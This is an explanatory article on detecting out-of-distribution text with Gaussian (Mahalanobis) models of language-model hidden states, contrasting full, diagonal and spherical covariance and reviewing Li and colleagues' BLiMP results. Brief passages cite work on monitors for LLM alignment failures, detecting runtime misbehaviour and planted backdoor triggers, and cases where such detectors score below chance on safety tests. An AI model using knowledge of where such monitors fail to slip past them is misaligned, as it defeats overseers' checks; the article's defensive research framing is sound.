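# Detecting unusual inputs with Gaussian models of language-model hidden states: full and restricted covariance

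## From hidden states to a score for unusual text

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs that differ from a body of familiar data, usually the data a machine-learning system was trained on. Inputs that resemble the familiar data are called in-distribution. The task matters because neural networks often fail on unfamiliar inputs without any outward sign. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a network that classifies handwritten digits, and it still gave its top digit an average probability of 91%. Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022) reported a related problem with language models in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*. Their summarisation model, trained on BBC news, often summarised CNN articles as "All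 images are copyrighted".

Some detectors work on the vectors that a language model computes internally. The simplest fits a single multivariate Gaussian, the many-dimensional version of the bell curve, to the vectors of familiar text, then flags new text whose vectors have a low probability density under that Gaussian. The method uses the Mahalanobis distance, which the statistician P. C. Mahalanobis introduced in 1936. It is still used on current models. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) tests whether it can detect conversations unlike those in the training data.

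### Hidden states, layers and tokens

A language model splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a starting vector that does not yet depend on the surrounding words. Each layer in a stack then recomputes every token's vector using information from other tokens, so "bank" ends up with a different vector in a sentence about rivers than in a sentence about loans. The vector the model computes for one token at one layer is called a hidden state, or contextual embedding. The base version of BERT, a much-studied Google model, has 12 layers, and each of its hidden states has 768 coordinates. Hidden states in Llama-3-8B, a newer and larger model from Meta, have 4,096 coordinates.

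A text of 40 tokens therefore has 40 hidden states at every layer, while the detector has to end up with one number. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *How is BERT surprised?*, score each hidden state separately and add up the scores. Ren and colleagues do it the other way round. They average the hidden states $h_1, \dots, h_L$ of a text into one vector and score only that:

$$z = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L} h_i$$

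Mean pooling averages the token vectors before scoring, so deviations in opposite directions cancel, a weakness that later detectors try to repair. Pooling also leaves far fewer vectors for the fit. Li and colleagues used 1,000 sentences with about 15 tokens each, which gives some 15,000 token vectors but would give only 1,000 pooled ones. On the other hand, a sum of token scores usually grows with the length of the text. This matters little when the two sentences being compared differ by a single word, as in most of Li and colleagues' comparisons, but it matters a good deal when one text is a tweet and the other a news article. Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models*, avoid this problem by averaging the token scores.

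Another, simpler option is to use only the last token's hidden state. In models that generate text from left to right, a token's hidden state depends only on that token and the ones before it, so only the last token's vector can reflect the whole prompt. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) also uses the last token, but the vectors it scores are the changes in that token's hidden state from one layer to the next.

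The detector's user must also choose which layer's hidden states to model. Ren and colleagues use the final layer, but a middle layer works better for many other purposes. In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) compared all layers of several models on 32 tasks, such as classifying and clustering texts. In nearly every task some intermediate layer beat the last, by 2% to 16% on average. This is only indirect evidence for OOD detection, since a layer can be good for sorting texts by topic and still be poor at showing that a text is odd. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints* also reports that the best layers to examine depend on the model. The traces of a backdoor (a hidden trigger that an attacker has planted in the model) were clearest in the middle layers of Llama-3 and in the late layers of Gemma-2. Vazhentsev and colleagues compute a score at every layer and combine the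 scores with a linear regression, which, unlike the plain Gaussian detector, needs examples that someone has already graded as right or wrong.

### What counts as out-of-distribution

A text $x$ is out-of-distribution (OOD) when $p_{\text{ID}}(x) < \epsilon$, where $p_{\text{ID}}$ is the probability distribution of in-distribution texts and $\epsilon$ is a small threshold. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) uses this definition and adds that a detector's score need not be a proper probability density. Ideally, the score just ranks texts in the same order as the density would.

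Nobody knows $p_{\text{ID}}$ for text, so reference text takes its place, and the choice of reference text determines what counts as unusual. Li and colleagues fit their Gaussian to sentences from the British National Corpus, a collection of ordinary English, so an unusual sentence is one unlike ordinary English. Ren and colleagues fit theirs to the summarisation model's own training articles. Vazhentsev and colleagues want to find untrue answers from general-purpose models, whose training data are enormous and mostly secret. Neither kind of reference text would be useful for this, so they keep only tokens from responses that pass a correctness check, and an unusual token is one unlike the tokens in those responses.

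*Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (2021) distinguishes two ways a text can depart from the reference text, for systems that sort texts into classes. In a background shift, features unrelated to the class change. For example, a system trained to tell good film reviews from bad ones might receive book reviews, where the praise sounds much the same but the word "book" replaces "movie". In a semantic shift, the class itself is new, as when a flight-booking assistant receives a request for meal vouchers. Researchers also distinguish near from far OOD. For Ren and colleagues' model, which was trained on BBC articles, news from other publishers is near and chat dialogue is far.

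### Fitting the Gaussian and scoring a text

The language model stays frozen throughout, meaning that its weights do not change. One runs the reference text through it, collects $n$ vectors $x_1, \dots, x_n$ at the chosen layer, each with $D$ coordinates, and computes their mean and covariance matrix:

$$\mu = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i, \qquad \Sigma = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-\mu)(x_i-\mu)^\top$$

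The mean is the centre of the cloud of vectors. The covariance matrix has $D$ rows and $D$ columns. Its diagonal holds the variance of each coordinate, and the entry in row $j$ and column $k$ measures how much coordinates $j$ and $k$ vary together. The fitted detector consists of only the mean and the covariance matrix, and fitting it requires no training loop.

The Gaussian with this mean and covariance assigns a new vector $x$ the density

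$$p(x) = \frac{1}{(2\pi)^{D/2}\,|\Sigma|^{1/2}}\exp\!\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}(x-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)\right)$$

where $|\Sigma|$ is the determinant of the covariance matrix. In hundreds of dimensions such densities are too small or too large for convenient arithmetic, so one takes the logarithm. With a minus sign in front, high values then mean unusual vectors:

$$-\log p(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,d^2(x) + \tfrac{D}{2}\log(2\pi) + \tfrac{1}{2}\log|\Sigma|, \qquad d^2(x) = (x-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)$$

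The quantity $d^2(x)$ is the squared Mahalanobis distance. The other two terms contain no $x$, so they are the same for every vector. The negative log density is thus half the squared Mahalanobis distance plus a constant, and the two rank vectors identically. (Li and colleagues leave out the half when they put this into words, though their equation includes it. For a ranking it makes no difference.)

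The constant does matter when one sums negative log densities over the tokens of a text, as Li and colleagues do, because its contribution then grows with the number of tokens. Averaging over tokens removes this problem. Summing also treats the tokens as independent draws from the Gaussian, which they are not, so the total is better read as a score than as the true probability of the sentence.

The effect of the inverse matrix $\Sigma^{-1}$ is easiest to understand when the coordinates are uncorrelated. To get the squared distance in that case, we divide each deviation from the mean by that coordinate's standard deviation, square it, and sum the results. A deviation of 1 adds 0.25 to the squared distance if the coordinate's standard deviation is 2, but 100 if it is 0.1. Small deviations therefore count heavily in coordinates that vary little across the reference text.

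To turn the score into a decision, one holds back part of the reference text from the fit, scores it with the finished detector and sets a threshold so that a chosen share passes. Hofmann and colleagues give 95% as the typical share, which means the detector flags about one in twenty ordinary texts. The vectors need not follow a Gaussian exactly for this step, because the threshold comes from the observed scores. A threshold set on the vectors used in the fit would flag too many ordinary texts. The average squared distance of those vectors is exactly $D$ (768 for BERT) whenever $\Sigma$ has an inverse, because the mean and covariance were computed from them. New vectors from the same source tend to score higher, and can score much higher when there is little reference text.

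### Full, diagonal and spherical covariance

The matrix $\Sigma$ above is a full covariance matrix. It contains $D(D+1)/2$ separate numbers, or 295,296 for 768 coordinates, because the covariance of $j$ with $k$ equals that of $k$ with $j$. The matrix must also be invertible, but an estimate from too few vectors is not. In that case practitioners blend the estimate with a simpler matrix, which is called shrinkage.

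A diagonal covariance matrix keeps the variances $\sigma_1^2, \dots, \sigma_D^2$ and sets every covariance to zero. The squared distance becomes a plain sum over coordinates:

$$\Sigma_{\text{diag}} = \begin{pmatrix}\sigma_1^2 & & 0\\ & \ddots & \\ 0 & & \sigma_D^2\end{pmatrix}, \qquad d^2_{\text{diag}}(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{D}\frac{(x_j-\mu_j)^2}{\sigma_j^2}$$

It needs 768 numbers for BERT and no matrix inversion. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints* uses this form for the score at each layer, arguing that misbehaviour shows up most clearly in coordinates that vary little across clean inputs.

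A spherical covariance goes one step further and gives all coordinates the same variance $\sigma^2$, normally the average of the individual ones:

$$\Sigma_{\text{sph}} = \sigma^2 I, \qquad d^2_{\text{sph}}(x) = \frac{\lVert x-\mu\rVert^2}{\sigma^2}$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix and $\lVert x-\mu\rVert$ is the Euclidean distance from the mean. Since $\sigma^2$ is the same for every score, the ranking depends only on this distance. The contours of equal density are spheres in this case. For a diagonal matrix they are ellipsoids whose axes are parallel to the coordinate axes, and for a full matrix the ellipsoids can tilt in any direction.

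### With class labels and without

So far the reference text has been a single cloud of vectors. Sometimes it comes with labels, for instance when every example request to a banking assistant carries the name of the service that the customer wants. The best-known version of the detector uses such labels. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, developed it for image classifiers. They compute one mean for each class $c$ and a single covariance matrix that all the classes share:

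$$\mu_c = \frac{1}{N_c}\sum_{i:\,y_i=c} f(x_i), \qquad \Sigma = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{c}\sum_{i:\,y_i=c}\bigl(f(x_i)-\mu_c\bigr)\bigl(f(x_i)-\mu_c\bigr)^\top$$

In these formulas $x_i$ is an input, $y_i$ its label and $f(x_i)$ the vector at the network's second-to-last layer. $N_c$ counts the examples of class $c$, and $N$ counts all of them. The class-conditional score of a new input is its squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean:

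$$d^2_{\text{class}}(x) = \min_c\,\bigl(f(x)-\mu_c\bigr)^\top\Sigma^{-1}\bigl(f(x)-\mu_c\bigr)$$

Lee and colleagues put a minus sign in front, so in their tables a high score means a familiar input.

Lee and colleagues base their case for sharing the covariance on the softmax, the function most classifiers use to turn one linear score per class into probabilities. If the vectors of each class follow a Gaussian and all classes share the same $\Sigma$, Bayes' rule gives the probability of each class for a vector $v$. The term $v^\top\Sigma^{-1}v$ appears in the exponent for every class and cancels. The remaining exponent is linear in $v$, with weights $\Sigma^{-1}\mu_c$, as in a softmax classifier. They conclude that the vectors of a trained classifier might follow such Gaussians. The argument shows only that this is possible, since other distributions can lead to the same softmax.

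In *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020) thought the shared covariance implausible because the classes in a trained network tend to spread outwards from the origin in different directions. They tried a marginal score that ignores the class labels. It uses one mean for all the data and the covariance around that mean, which is the single Gaussian of the formulas above. Its covariance matrix is larger than Lee and colleagues' because it also includes the spread between the class means. On a standard image test (everyday objects as in-distribution, photographs of house numbers as OOD), the two versions performed equally well to two decimal places.

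The same holds, more loosely, for text. *Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection* (Podolskiy, Lipin and colleagues, 2021) compared both versions on requests to dialogue systems, one of which distinguishes 150 kinds of request, and found little difference between the two versions. The class-conditional form is still used where labels already exist. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) applies it to a prompt filter, with one mean for safe prompts and one for unsafe ones. A prompt close to the unsafe mean is in-distribution for this detector, so the filter itself has to block it. The distance is meant to catch prompts unlike either group. For general text, which has no labels, Li and colleagues and Ren and colleagues both use the marginal form.

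### Rival scores and how to compare them

Most comparisons include two other scores as baselines. The maximum softmax probability, which Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed, is the probability that a classifier assigns to its top class, and a low value indicates an OOD input. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability that a language model assigns to each token given the preceding tokens, so text that the model predicts poorly has high perplexity.

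The usual measure for all these scores is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a random OOD input scores as more unusual than a random in-distribution one, and computing it doesn't require a threshold. Suppose a detector gives 20 in-distribution texts the whole-number scores from 1 to 20, and gives four OOD texts the scores 12.5, 18.5, 25 and 30. The OOD text at 12.5 scores higher than 12 of the in-distribution texts, the one at 18.5 scores higher than 18, and the other two score higher than all 20. The OOD text therefore scores higher in 70 of the 80 possible pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.875. A perfect detector gets 1, and one that scores texts at random gets 0.5 on average.

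FPR95 is the false positive rate at the threshold that gives a true positive rate of 95%, and its value depends on which class counts as positive. If in-distribution is positive, 19 of the 20 ordinary texts must fall below the threshold, so it lies just above 19. Two of the four OOD texts, at 12.5 and 18.5, also fall below it, so FPR95 is 50%. If OOD is positive, the detector must flag at least 95% of the OOD texts. With only four, that means all of them, so the threshold can be no higher than 12.5. The detector then wrongly flags the eight ordinary texts from 13 to 20, and FPR95 is 40%.

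Papers differ on which class they treat as positive. Hofmann and colleagues treat in-distribution as positive, as do Lee and colleagues, who report the complement of the false positive rate (the share of OOD inputs that the detector catches). *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* treats OOD as positive. Podolskiy and colleagues report FPR95 both ways, and the two figures can differ widely. For one older type of network, with maximum softmax probability as the score, FPR95 was 31.2% with OOD as positive and 50.7% with in-distribution as positive, on the same data.

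A detector with a high AUROC can also have a poor FPR95. In the house-number test, Lee and colleagues' basic score had an AUROC of 93.9%, but at the threshold that passed 95% of the ordinary images, it missed 45% of the OOD ones. With near-OOD text, both figures can be poor. Hofmann and colleagues applied the single Gaussian with mean pooling to the inputs of a summarisation model for BBC news. It detected chat dialogues almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 99.8% and an FPR95 of 0.2%, but for CNN and Daily Mail articles the AUROC was 69.0% and the FPR95 was 92.2%.

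The kind of shift also affects how well competing methods work. In *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, perplexity reached an AUROC of 97.9% when the shift was from short film-review sentences to longer film reviews, against 66.2% for maximum softmax probability. When news topics were missing from the training data, maximum softmax probability did better, with 78.9% against 60.2%. A comparison on one pair of datasets is therefore weak evidence of which method works better in general.

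AUROC can fall below 0.5. *Trust The Typical* (2026) reports values as low as 0.22 for the Mahalanobis distance on text embeddings in safety tests. An AUROC of 0.22 means that a text the detector should have flagged was usually closer to the mean than an ordinary text was.

Neither metric reflects how rare OOD inputs are. If one text in a thousand is OOD and the threshold passes 95% of ordinary texts, the detector flags about 50 ordinary texts and at most one OOD text per thousand, even with an AUROC close to 1. Hendrycks and Gimpel therefore also report the area under the precision-recall curve, which depends on the share of positive examples.

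## A single Gaussian tested on ungrammatical and implausible sentences

Li and colleagues ran the most direct comparison of full, diagonal and spherical covariance, though their main aim was to find the layer of a language model at which an error in a sentence first shows. A language model gives word probabilities only at its final layer, so they measured oddness at the layers below by fitting a Gaussian to each layer's hidden states. They varied the covariance matrix, the number of Gaussians, the reference text and the way of combining token scores. They also tried replacing the Gaussian with a one-class SVM, a kernel method that learns a boundary around the reference data.

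### The experiment

The three language models were the base versions of BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet. RoBERTa has the same design as BERT but was trained on more data. XLNet was trained to predict the words of a sentence in varying orders. All three compute a token's hidden state from the words on both sides of it, so a wrong word can affect its neighbours' vectors as well as its own. They have the same number of layers and coordinates, and the starting vectors count as layer 0. The accompanying code, *layerwise-anomaly* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2021), takes the reference sentences from a four-million-word sample of the British National Corpus.

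Li and colleagues tested the Gaussian on BLiMP, a collection of 67,000 sentence pairs in 67 sets of 1,000. Each pair, generated from templates, has one acceptable sentence and one that breaks a rule of English, such as "The cats licked themselves" and "The cats licked itself". They count a pair as correct if the unacceptable sentence has the higher total score. Guessing gives an accuracy of 0.5.

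This test is easier than AUROC because it compares each bad sentence only with its own counterpart, which has nearly the same words, topic and length. Most of what makes one sentence score higher than another therefore cancels out.

The best result was 0.830, with RoBERTa. GPT-2, the best model in the original BLiMP tests, had reached 0.801 by comparing the probabilities of the two sentences. A larger version of RoBERTa had reached 0.865 with a slower method that hides each word in turn and adds up the log-probabilities the model gives to the hidden words. The Gaussian's mean and covariance matrix were fitted without any ungrammatical examples, yet its score was close to those of methods that use the model's predictions.

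### Which layer, and how much text

Accuracy peaked at layer 9 in BERT, layer 11 in RoBERTa and layer 6 in XLNet, and dropped sharply at the last layer in all three. Li and colleagues think the last layer is too specialised for the models' training task of predicting words. Their result fits what Skean and colleagues later found on other tasks. But the three peaks are far apart for models of the same depth, and they don't give a rule for choosing a layer in another model.

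Li and colleagues chose these layers by their accuracy on BLiMP, using the same pairs they report results on. With 13 layers to choose from and 67,000 pairs, this can't have inflated the accuracy much. But someone using such a detector often has no bad sentences to compare layers with. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, made their own by inserting random words into ordinary sentences, deleting words or shuffling five consecutive words. They then chose the layer at which a classifier best told the damaged sentences from the originals. Their classifier needs labels and is not a Gaussian, but one could choose the layer for a Gaussian in the same way. The best layers were again well below the top: layer 10 of 16 in Llama-3.2-1B, 11 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B and 18 of 42 in Gemma-2-9B.

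Li and colleagues fitted Gaussians to between 10 and 10,000 sentences. For all three models, pair accuracy levelled off at about 1,000 sentences, the number they then used for everything else. The covariance estimate may still be changing at that point, because two sentences that share most of their words also share much of the error in their distances, and this shared error cancels when the distances are compared.

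### Rare words score as unusual

At the lower layers, the Gaussian is largely a detector of rare words. Li and colleagues scored every token in 5,000 further sentences from the British National Corpus and correlated the scores with the logarithm of each token's frequency. The correlation was high at the lower layers and shrank towards the upper ones. In BERT and RoBERTa a little of it remained at the last layer, and in XLNet it eventually disappeared. Frequent words lay near the centre of the Gaussian and rare words at the edge. (The paper gives the correlation as positive. That is the sign for the log density, since frequent words have low scores.)

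The cause is probably that running text consists mostly of common words, which therefore supply most of the vectors in the fit and determine where the mean lies. Li and colleagues also projected RoBERTa's vectors onto two dimensions at layers 1, 4, 7 and 10, and at each layer the rarest 20% of tokens occupied a different region from the rest. They could not explain why the correlation weakens in higher layers. The projections don't explain it either, because the two groups look about equally separate at all four layers.

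In BLiMP the effect mostly cancels, since the two sentences in each pair share nearly all their words. It doesn't cancel when someone scores single documents to find unusual ones, so a medical report could get a high score at a low layer merely because its vocabulary is rare in the reference text. A possible remedy is to subtract from each vector the average vector of the same token before fitting anything, so that the identity of the word can't drive the result. Li and Kim (2026) do this in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, but their method needs labelled sentences, and they did not try the subtraction with a Gaussian.

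### Varying the detector

For the remaining comparisons, Li and colleagues used layer 11 of RoBERTa and 1,000 reference sentences, and changed one other setting at a time. The standard detector uses one Gaussian with full covariance, sums the token scores and draws its reference text from all genres. It has an accuracy of 0.830 and appears in four of the five rows.

| What varies | Accuracy on BLiMP |
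|---|---|
| Covariance matrix | full 0.830; diagonal 0.755; spherical 0.752 |
| Number of Gaussians in a mixture | one 0.830; two 0.841; four 0.836; eight 0.849; sixteen 0.827 |
| One-class SVM instead of a Gaussian, by kernel | radial 0.738; linear 0.726; polynomial 0.725 |
| Combining the token scores | sum 0.830; maximum 0.773 |
| Genre of the reference text | fiction 0.840; all genres 0.830; news 0.828; academic 0.797; spoken 0.795 |

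Switching from full to diagonal covariance lowers accuracy by 7.5 percentage points, or about 5,000 pairs, and raises the number of errors by 44%. Switching from diagonal to spherical covariance lowers accuracy by only another 0.3 points. At this layer, then, knowing how much each coordinate varies on its own hardly helps. Almost all of the gain comes from the covariances between coordinates, which make it possible to detect combinations of values that ordinary text rarely produces. Li and colleagues remark only that the full matrix has the most parameters.

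The choice of layer may exaggerate the gap. Layer 11 is where the full-covariance Gaussian did best, and a diagonal one might do best at another layer. A fairer comparison would test each kind of covariance matrix at its own best layer, which could narrow the 7.5-point gap but seems unlikely to close it. It would also cover BERT and XLNet, for which the paper has no diagonal or spherical results.

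The mixture results are harder to interpret. Accuracy goes up with two Gaussians, down with four, up with eight and down again with sixteen, where the same 15,000 or so vectors are used to estimate sixteen covariance matrices. If the 67,000 pairs were independent, the standard error of an accuracy near 0.83 would be about 0.0015. The true figure is larger because the pairs come from a limited number of templates, but the changes still look too big to come from the choice of test pairs alone. Some of them may reflect which 1,000 sentences were used for fitting, or the starting point of the fitting algorithm. The paper doesn't show whether they do, because it gives one accuracy per setting and no spread over repeated samples. Li and Kim, by contrast, fitted each of their classifiers to 100 random samples. Li and colleagues judged the 1.9-point gain from eight Gaussians too small to justify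 the longer fitting time, and without repeated fits we can't be sure the gain is real.

Genre affected accuracy more than the number of Gaussians did, with 4.5 points between the best and worst genres and 2.2 between the best and worst mixtures. Li and colleagues suggest that the words and grammar of fiction and news are closer to BLiMP's short invented sentences, which is plausible. Spoken text may also have scored low because its sentences tend to be short. Since Li and colleagues held the number of sentences constant, the spoken fit may have used fewer token vectors. Having fewer vectors can't explain the equally low score of academic text, where sentences are usually long.

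All three one-class SVMs did worse than even the spherical Gaussian. A method that can draw a curved boundary should not normally lose to a plain distance from the mean, so the settings are the first thing to suspect. Li and colleagues used the defaults of scikit-learn, a standard Python library, and changed only the kernel. The results therefore show only how untuned one-class SVMs perform on these vectors.

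### Sums, maxima and the number of tokens

Taking the maximum judges a sentence only by its most unusual token. This scored 5.7 points lower than taking the sum. One possible reason is that both sentences in a pair may contain the same rare name. If that name has the highest score in both, the method compares two nearly equal numbers and ignores the actual error. A sum includes the wrong word's score wherever it ranks, and also reflects any disturbance in the surrounding vectors.

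The sum has a drawback of its own, because it includes the Gaussian's constant, here called $C$, once per token. For a sentence $s$ with $n$ token vectors $y_1, \dots, y_n$, the total is

$$S(s) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{n} d^2(y_i) + nC, \qquad C = \tfrac{D}{2}\log(2\pi) + \tfrac{1}{2}\log|\Sigma|$$

For a pair in which the unacceptable sentence $s'$ has $n'$ tokens, the difference between the totals is

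$$S(s') - S(s) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{n'} d^2(y'_i) - \sum_{i=1}^{n} d^2(y_i)\right) + (n'-n)\,C$$

The constant cancels only if the two sentences have the same number of tokens. Sentences with the same number of words may have different numbers of tokens, because a model can store "disgust" as one token and split "disgusts" into two.

A rough calculation shows how large the effect can be. With 768 coordinates, the first part of $C$ is about 706. The second part depends on how widely the vectors spread. If $|\Sigma|$ is what it would be with a variance of 0.01 in every direction, the second part is about −1,768 and $C$ is about −1,063. An ordinary extra token adds $C$ plus half its squared distance to the sentence's total. Half the squared distance averages 384 over the vectors used in the fit, so the extra token lowers the total by about 679.

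If every hidden state is multiplied by 10, in both the reference text and the test sentences, the squared Mahalanobis distances stay the same, but the variances become 1, $C$ becomes 706, and the same extra token raises the total by about 1,090. The result for a pair with unequal token counts can therefore depend on the scale of the vectors, which has nothing to do with grammar. For comparison, if the vectors followed the Gaussian, half the squared distance of a single token would have a standard deviation of only about 20.

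The constant $C$ also differs between the three kinds of covariance matrix. For the same data, the determinant of the full matrix is never larger than that of the diagonal one, which is never larger than that of the spherical one. $C$ is therefore lowest with full covariance, so an extra token raises the total least, or lowers it most. Some of the 7.5-point gap between full and diagonal could come from this and not from better distances. It could also have narrowed the gap, depending on whether the unacceptable sentences tend to have more tokens or fewer. Li and colleagues do not report how many BLiMP pairs have unequal token counts, and they did not try averaging over tokens, which would have removed the problem.

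### Wrong endings, mismatched verbs and unlikely events

To answer their main question, Li and colleagues compared three kinds of error. A morphosyntactic anomaly is a wrong word form, as in "the boy eat the sandwich". In a semantic anomaly, the verb does not suit its subject or object, as in "the house eats the sandwich". A commonsense anomaly describes something improbable in correct English, such as a customer serving a waitress.

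The test data were 12 sets of sentence pairs, three from BLiMP and nine from seven psycholinguistic studies. Most of those studies had measured how people's brains respond to odd sentences. Their materials control for factors such as word frequency, which is useful given the frequency effect, but each of their sets has only 30 to 120 pairs.

The surprisal gap, computed for each set and layer, is the average difference in score between the anomalous and the normal sentence, divided by the standard deviation of that difference. Unlike accuracy, it measures how much higher the anomalous sentence scores. If the differences follow a bell curve, a gap of 0 corresponds to an accuracy of 50% and a gap of 1 to about 84%.

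In RoBERTa, wrong word forms produced a clear gap from layer 3 or 4 onwards. Most semantic anomalies produced one only from about layer 9, and for commonsense anomalies the gap stayed near zero at every layer. However, one semantic set, with sentences such as "The pilot amazed the airplane", showed a gap in the early layers, like errors of form, so the difference between early and late gaps may not match the difference between grammar and meaning. Li and colleagues are cautious about this and recall that researchers once linked two brain responses to syntax and semantics, until later experiments found exceptions. In BERT and XLNet, only wrong word forms produced a gap.

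Li and colleagues also compared the Gaussian with the language models' own predictions. For the latter, they replaced the critical word with a mask and checked whether the model gave the right word a higher probability than the wrong one. This test requires the two sentences to differ in a single token, so they left out the pairs, about 30%, in which the critical word was missing from one of the models' vocabularies. This filter also makes unequal token counts much less of a concern than in the full BLiMP results. For each model, the Gaussian uses the layer that did best on BLiMP. An asterisk marks accuracies that are not significantly better than chance, and sizes are given before filtering.

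| Anomaly | Pairs | BERT: Gaussian / masked | RoBERTa: Gaussian / masked | XLNet: Gaussian / masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Morphosyntactic** | | | | |
| Verb does not agree with subject (BLiMP) | 2,000 | 0.953 / 0.955 | 0.971 / 0.957 | 0.827 / 0.584 |
| Noun does not agree with "that" or "these" (BLiMP) | 2,000 | 0.970 / 0.999 | 0.983 / 0.999 | 0.894 / 0.591 |
| "The cats won't eating" | 90 | 1.000 / 1.000 | 1.000 / 1.000 | 0.901 / 0.718 |
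| **Semantic** | | | | |
| Lifeless thing in a living role (BLiMP) | 2,000 | 0.644 / 0.787 | 0.767 / 0.754 | 0.675 / 0.657 |
| Pilot amazes airplane | 70 | 0.727 / 0.955 | 0.932 / 0.955 | 0.636* / 0.727 |
| Hamster entertains backpack | 30 | 0.556* / 1.000 | 0.944 / 1.000 | 0.667* / 0.556* |
| Cats bake food | 90 | 0.681 / 0.957 | 0.841 / 1.000 | 0.507* / 0.783 |
| Plane laughs on runway | 90 | 0.528* / 1.000 | 0.906 / 0.981 | 0.302* / 0.774 |
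| **Commonsense** | | | | |
| Hamster lifts backpack | 30 | 0.600* / 0.550* | 0.750 / 0.450* | 0.300* / 0.600* |
| "Checkmate" in a game of Monopoly | 34 | 0.458* / 0.708* | 0.583* / 0.875 | 0.625* / 0.667* |
| Customer serves waitress | 44 | 0.591* / not tested | 0.432* / not tested | 0.568* / not tested |
| Prosecutors accuse sheriffs | 120 | 0.470* / 0.924 | 0.485* / 0.939 | 0.500* / 0.712 |

On wrong word forms, the Gaussian roughly matches the masked test in BERT and RoBERTa and does much better in XLNet. XLNet's weak masked results may reflect the mask marker, which was not part of its training, more than how well it models grammar. On semantic anomalies, the Gaussian does fairly well with RoBERTa, but with BERT it falls to chance on two sets where the masked test makes no mistakes.

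XLNet's accuracy of 0.302 on the sentences about laughing planes is stranger. It is consistent with 16 correct pairs out of 53, well below chance. In most of these pairs, the absurd sentence was closer to the centre of the Gaussian than the sensible one.

The prosecutors and sheriffs are the most informative case. RoBERTa's predictions favour the expected word in 94% of the pairs, while the Gaussian is at chance, although both use the same network. The masked test measures how well a word fits its context, whereas the Gaussian measures how common a vector is across all contexts, and a sheriff as the object of a familiar verb probably gives an ordinary vector. Li and colleagues also note that the Gaussian adds up scores over the whole sentence, while the masked test scores a single position, and that the Gaussian is never given masked input. Whatever the reason, a Gaussian fitted to ordinary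 English at these layers is a poor tool for finding statements that are fluent but false.

RoBERTa's accuracy of 0.750 on hamsters that lift backpacks is an apparent exception in the commonsense rows. The accuracies in that row are all multiples of one twentieth, so about 20 pairs seem to have survived the filter, and 0.750 means 15 correct. Guessing would produce a result at least that far from 0.5 about 4% of the time, so one such result among the twelve Gaussian results on commonsense sets is not surprising. The masked test fails on this set with all three models, perhaps because the "possible" version, in which the hamster explores the backpack, is also unusual.

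### Larger models

BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet are small encoders by current standards, and all these results date from 2021. *Integrating Linguistic Theory and Neural Language Models* (Li, 2022), the lead author's doctoral thesis, presents the same experiments and numbers, without new models or repeated fits. In the closest later studies, Wang and colleagues and Li and Kim look for grammaticality in the hidden states of newer models. Neither study is a replication, because both fit classifiers to sentences labelled good or bad, whereas the Gaussian needs only ordinary text.

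Li and Kim's results do suggest that model size matters. They examined 25 models with between 14 million and 14 billion parameters, using the hidden state of the final punctuation mark. Their classifier computes the mean vectors of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, then scores a new sentence by its position along the line between them. Two spherical Gaussians with equal variance would give the same direction, so the method is similar to the spherical detector but uses labels. They fitted it to example sentences from linguistics articles and a syntax textbook, and tested it on BLiMP. It clearly beat a version with shuffled labels on 13% of BLiMP's 67 sets in the smallest model and on 94% in the largest. A single Gaussian might likewise do better on a larger model than it did on RoBERTa, but these results don't show whether it would.

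Li and Kim also checked whether their classifier was only detecting how probable a sentence is. They refitted it with improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones, and accuracy fell by at most 3.2 points in any model. So the hidden states carry information about grammar beyond the probability of the sentence. Wang and colleagues' classifier outperformed sentence probability on grammar but did worse on plausibility, a split like the one between the Gaussian and the masked test. In their case this is partly by design, since most of their artificial errors were errors of grammar.

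Their results also help in interpreting the Gaussian's 0.830, because they scored BLiMP both in pairs and with AUROC. Across six models with one to nine billion parameters, the classifier ranked 80% to 88% of the pairs correctly, a range that includes the Gaussian's 83%. Its AUROC, which compares every bad sentence with every good one, was only 0.71 to 0.79. Sentence probability, adjusted for length, ranked 75% to 80% of the pairs correctly but had an AUROC of about 0.6. Li and colleagues give no AUROC for the Gaussian, but it would probably be well below 0.83 too, since a summed score also depends on sentence length and, to some extent, on how rare the words are.

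## What a full covariance matrix detects that a diagonal one misses

On BLiMP, giving each coordinate its own variance raised accuracy by only 0.003 over a spherical covariance, while adding the covariances between coordinates raised it by another 0.075.

### An example with two coordinates

Suppose two coordinates of the reference vectors have mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9, so that when one is high the other is nearly always high too. The covariance matrix and its inverse are

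$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0.9\\ 0.9 & 1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma^{-1} = \frac{1}{0.19}\begin{pmatrix}1 & -0.9\\ -0.9 & 1\end{pmatrix}$$

and the squared Mahalanobis distance of a point $(a, b)$ is

$$d^2(a,b) = \frac{a^2 + b^2 - 1.8\,ab}{0.19}$$

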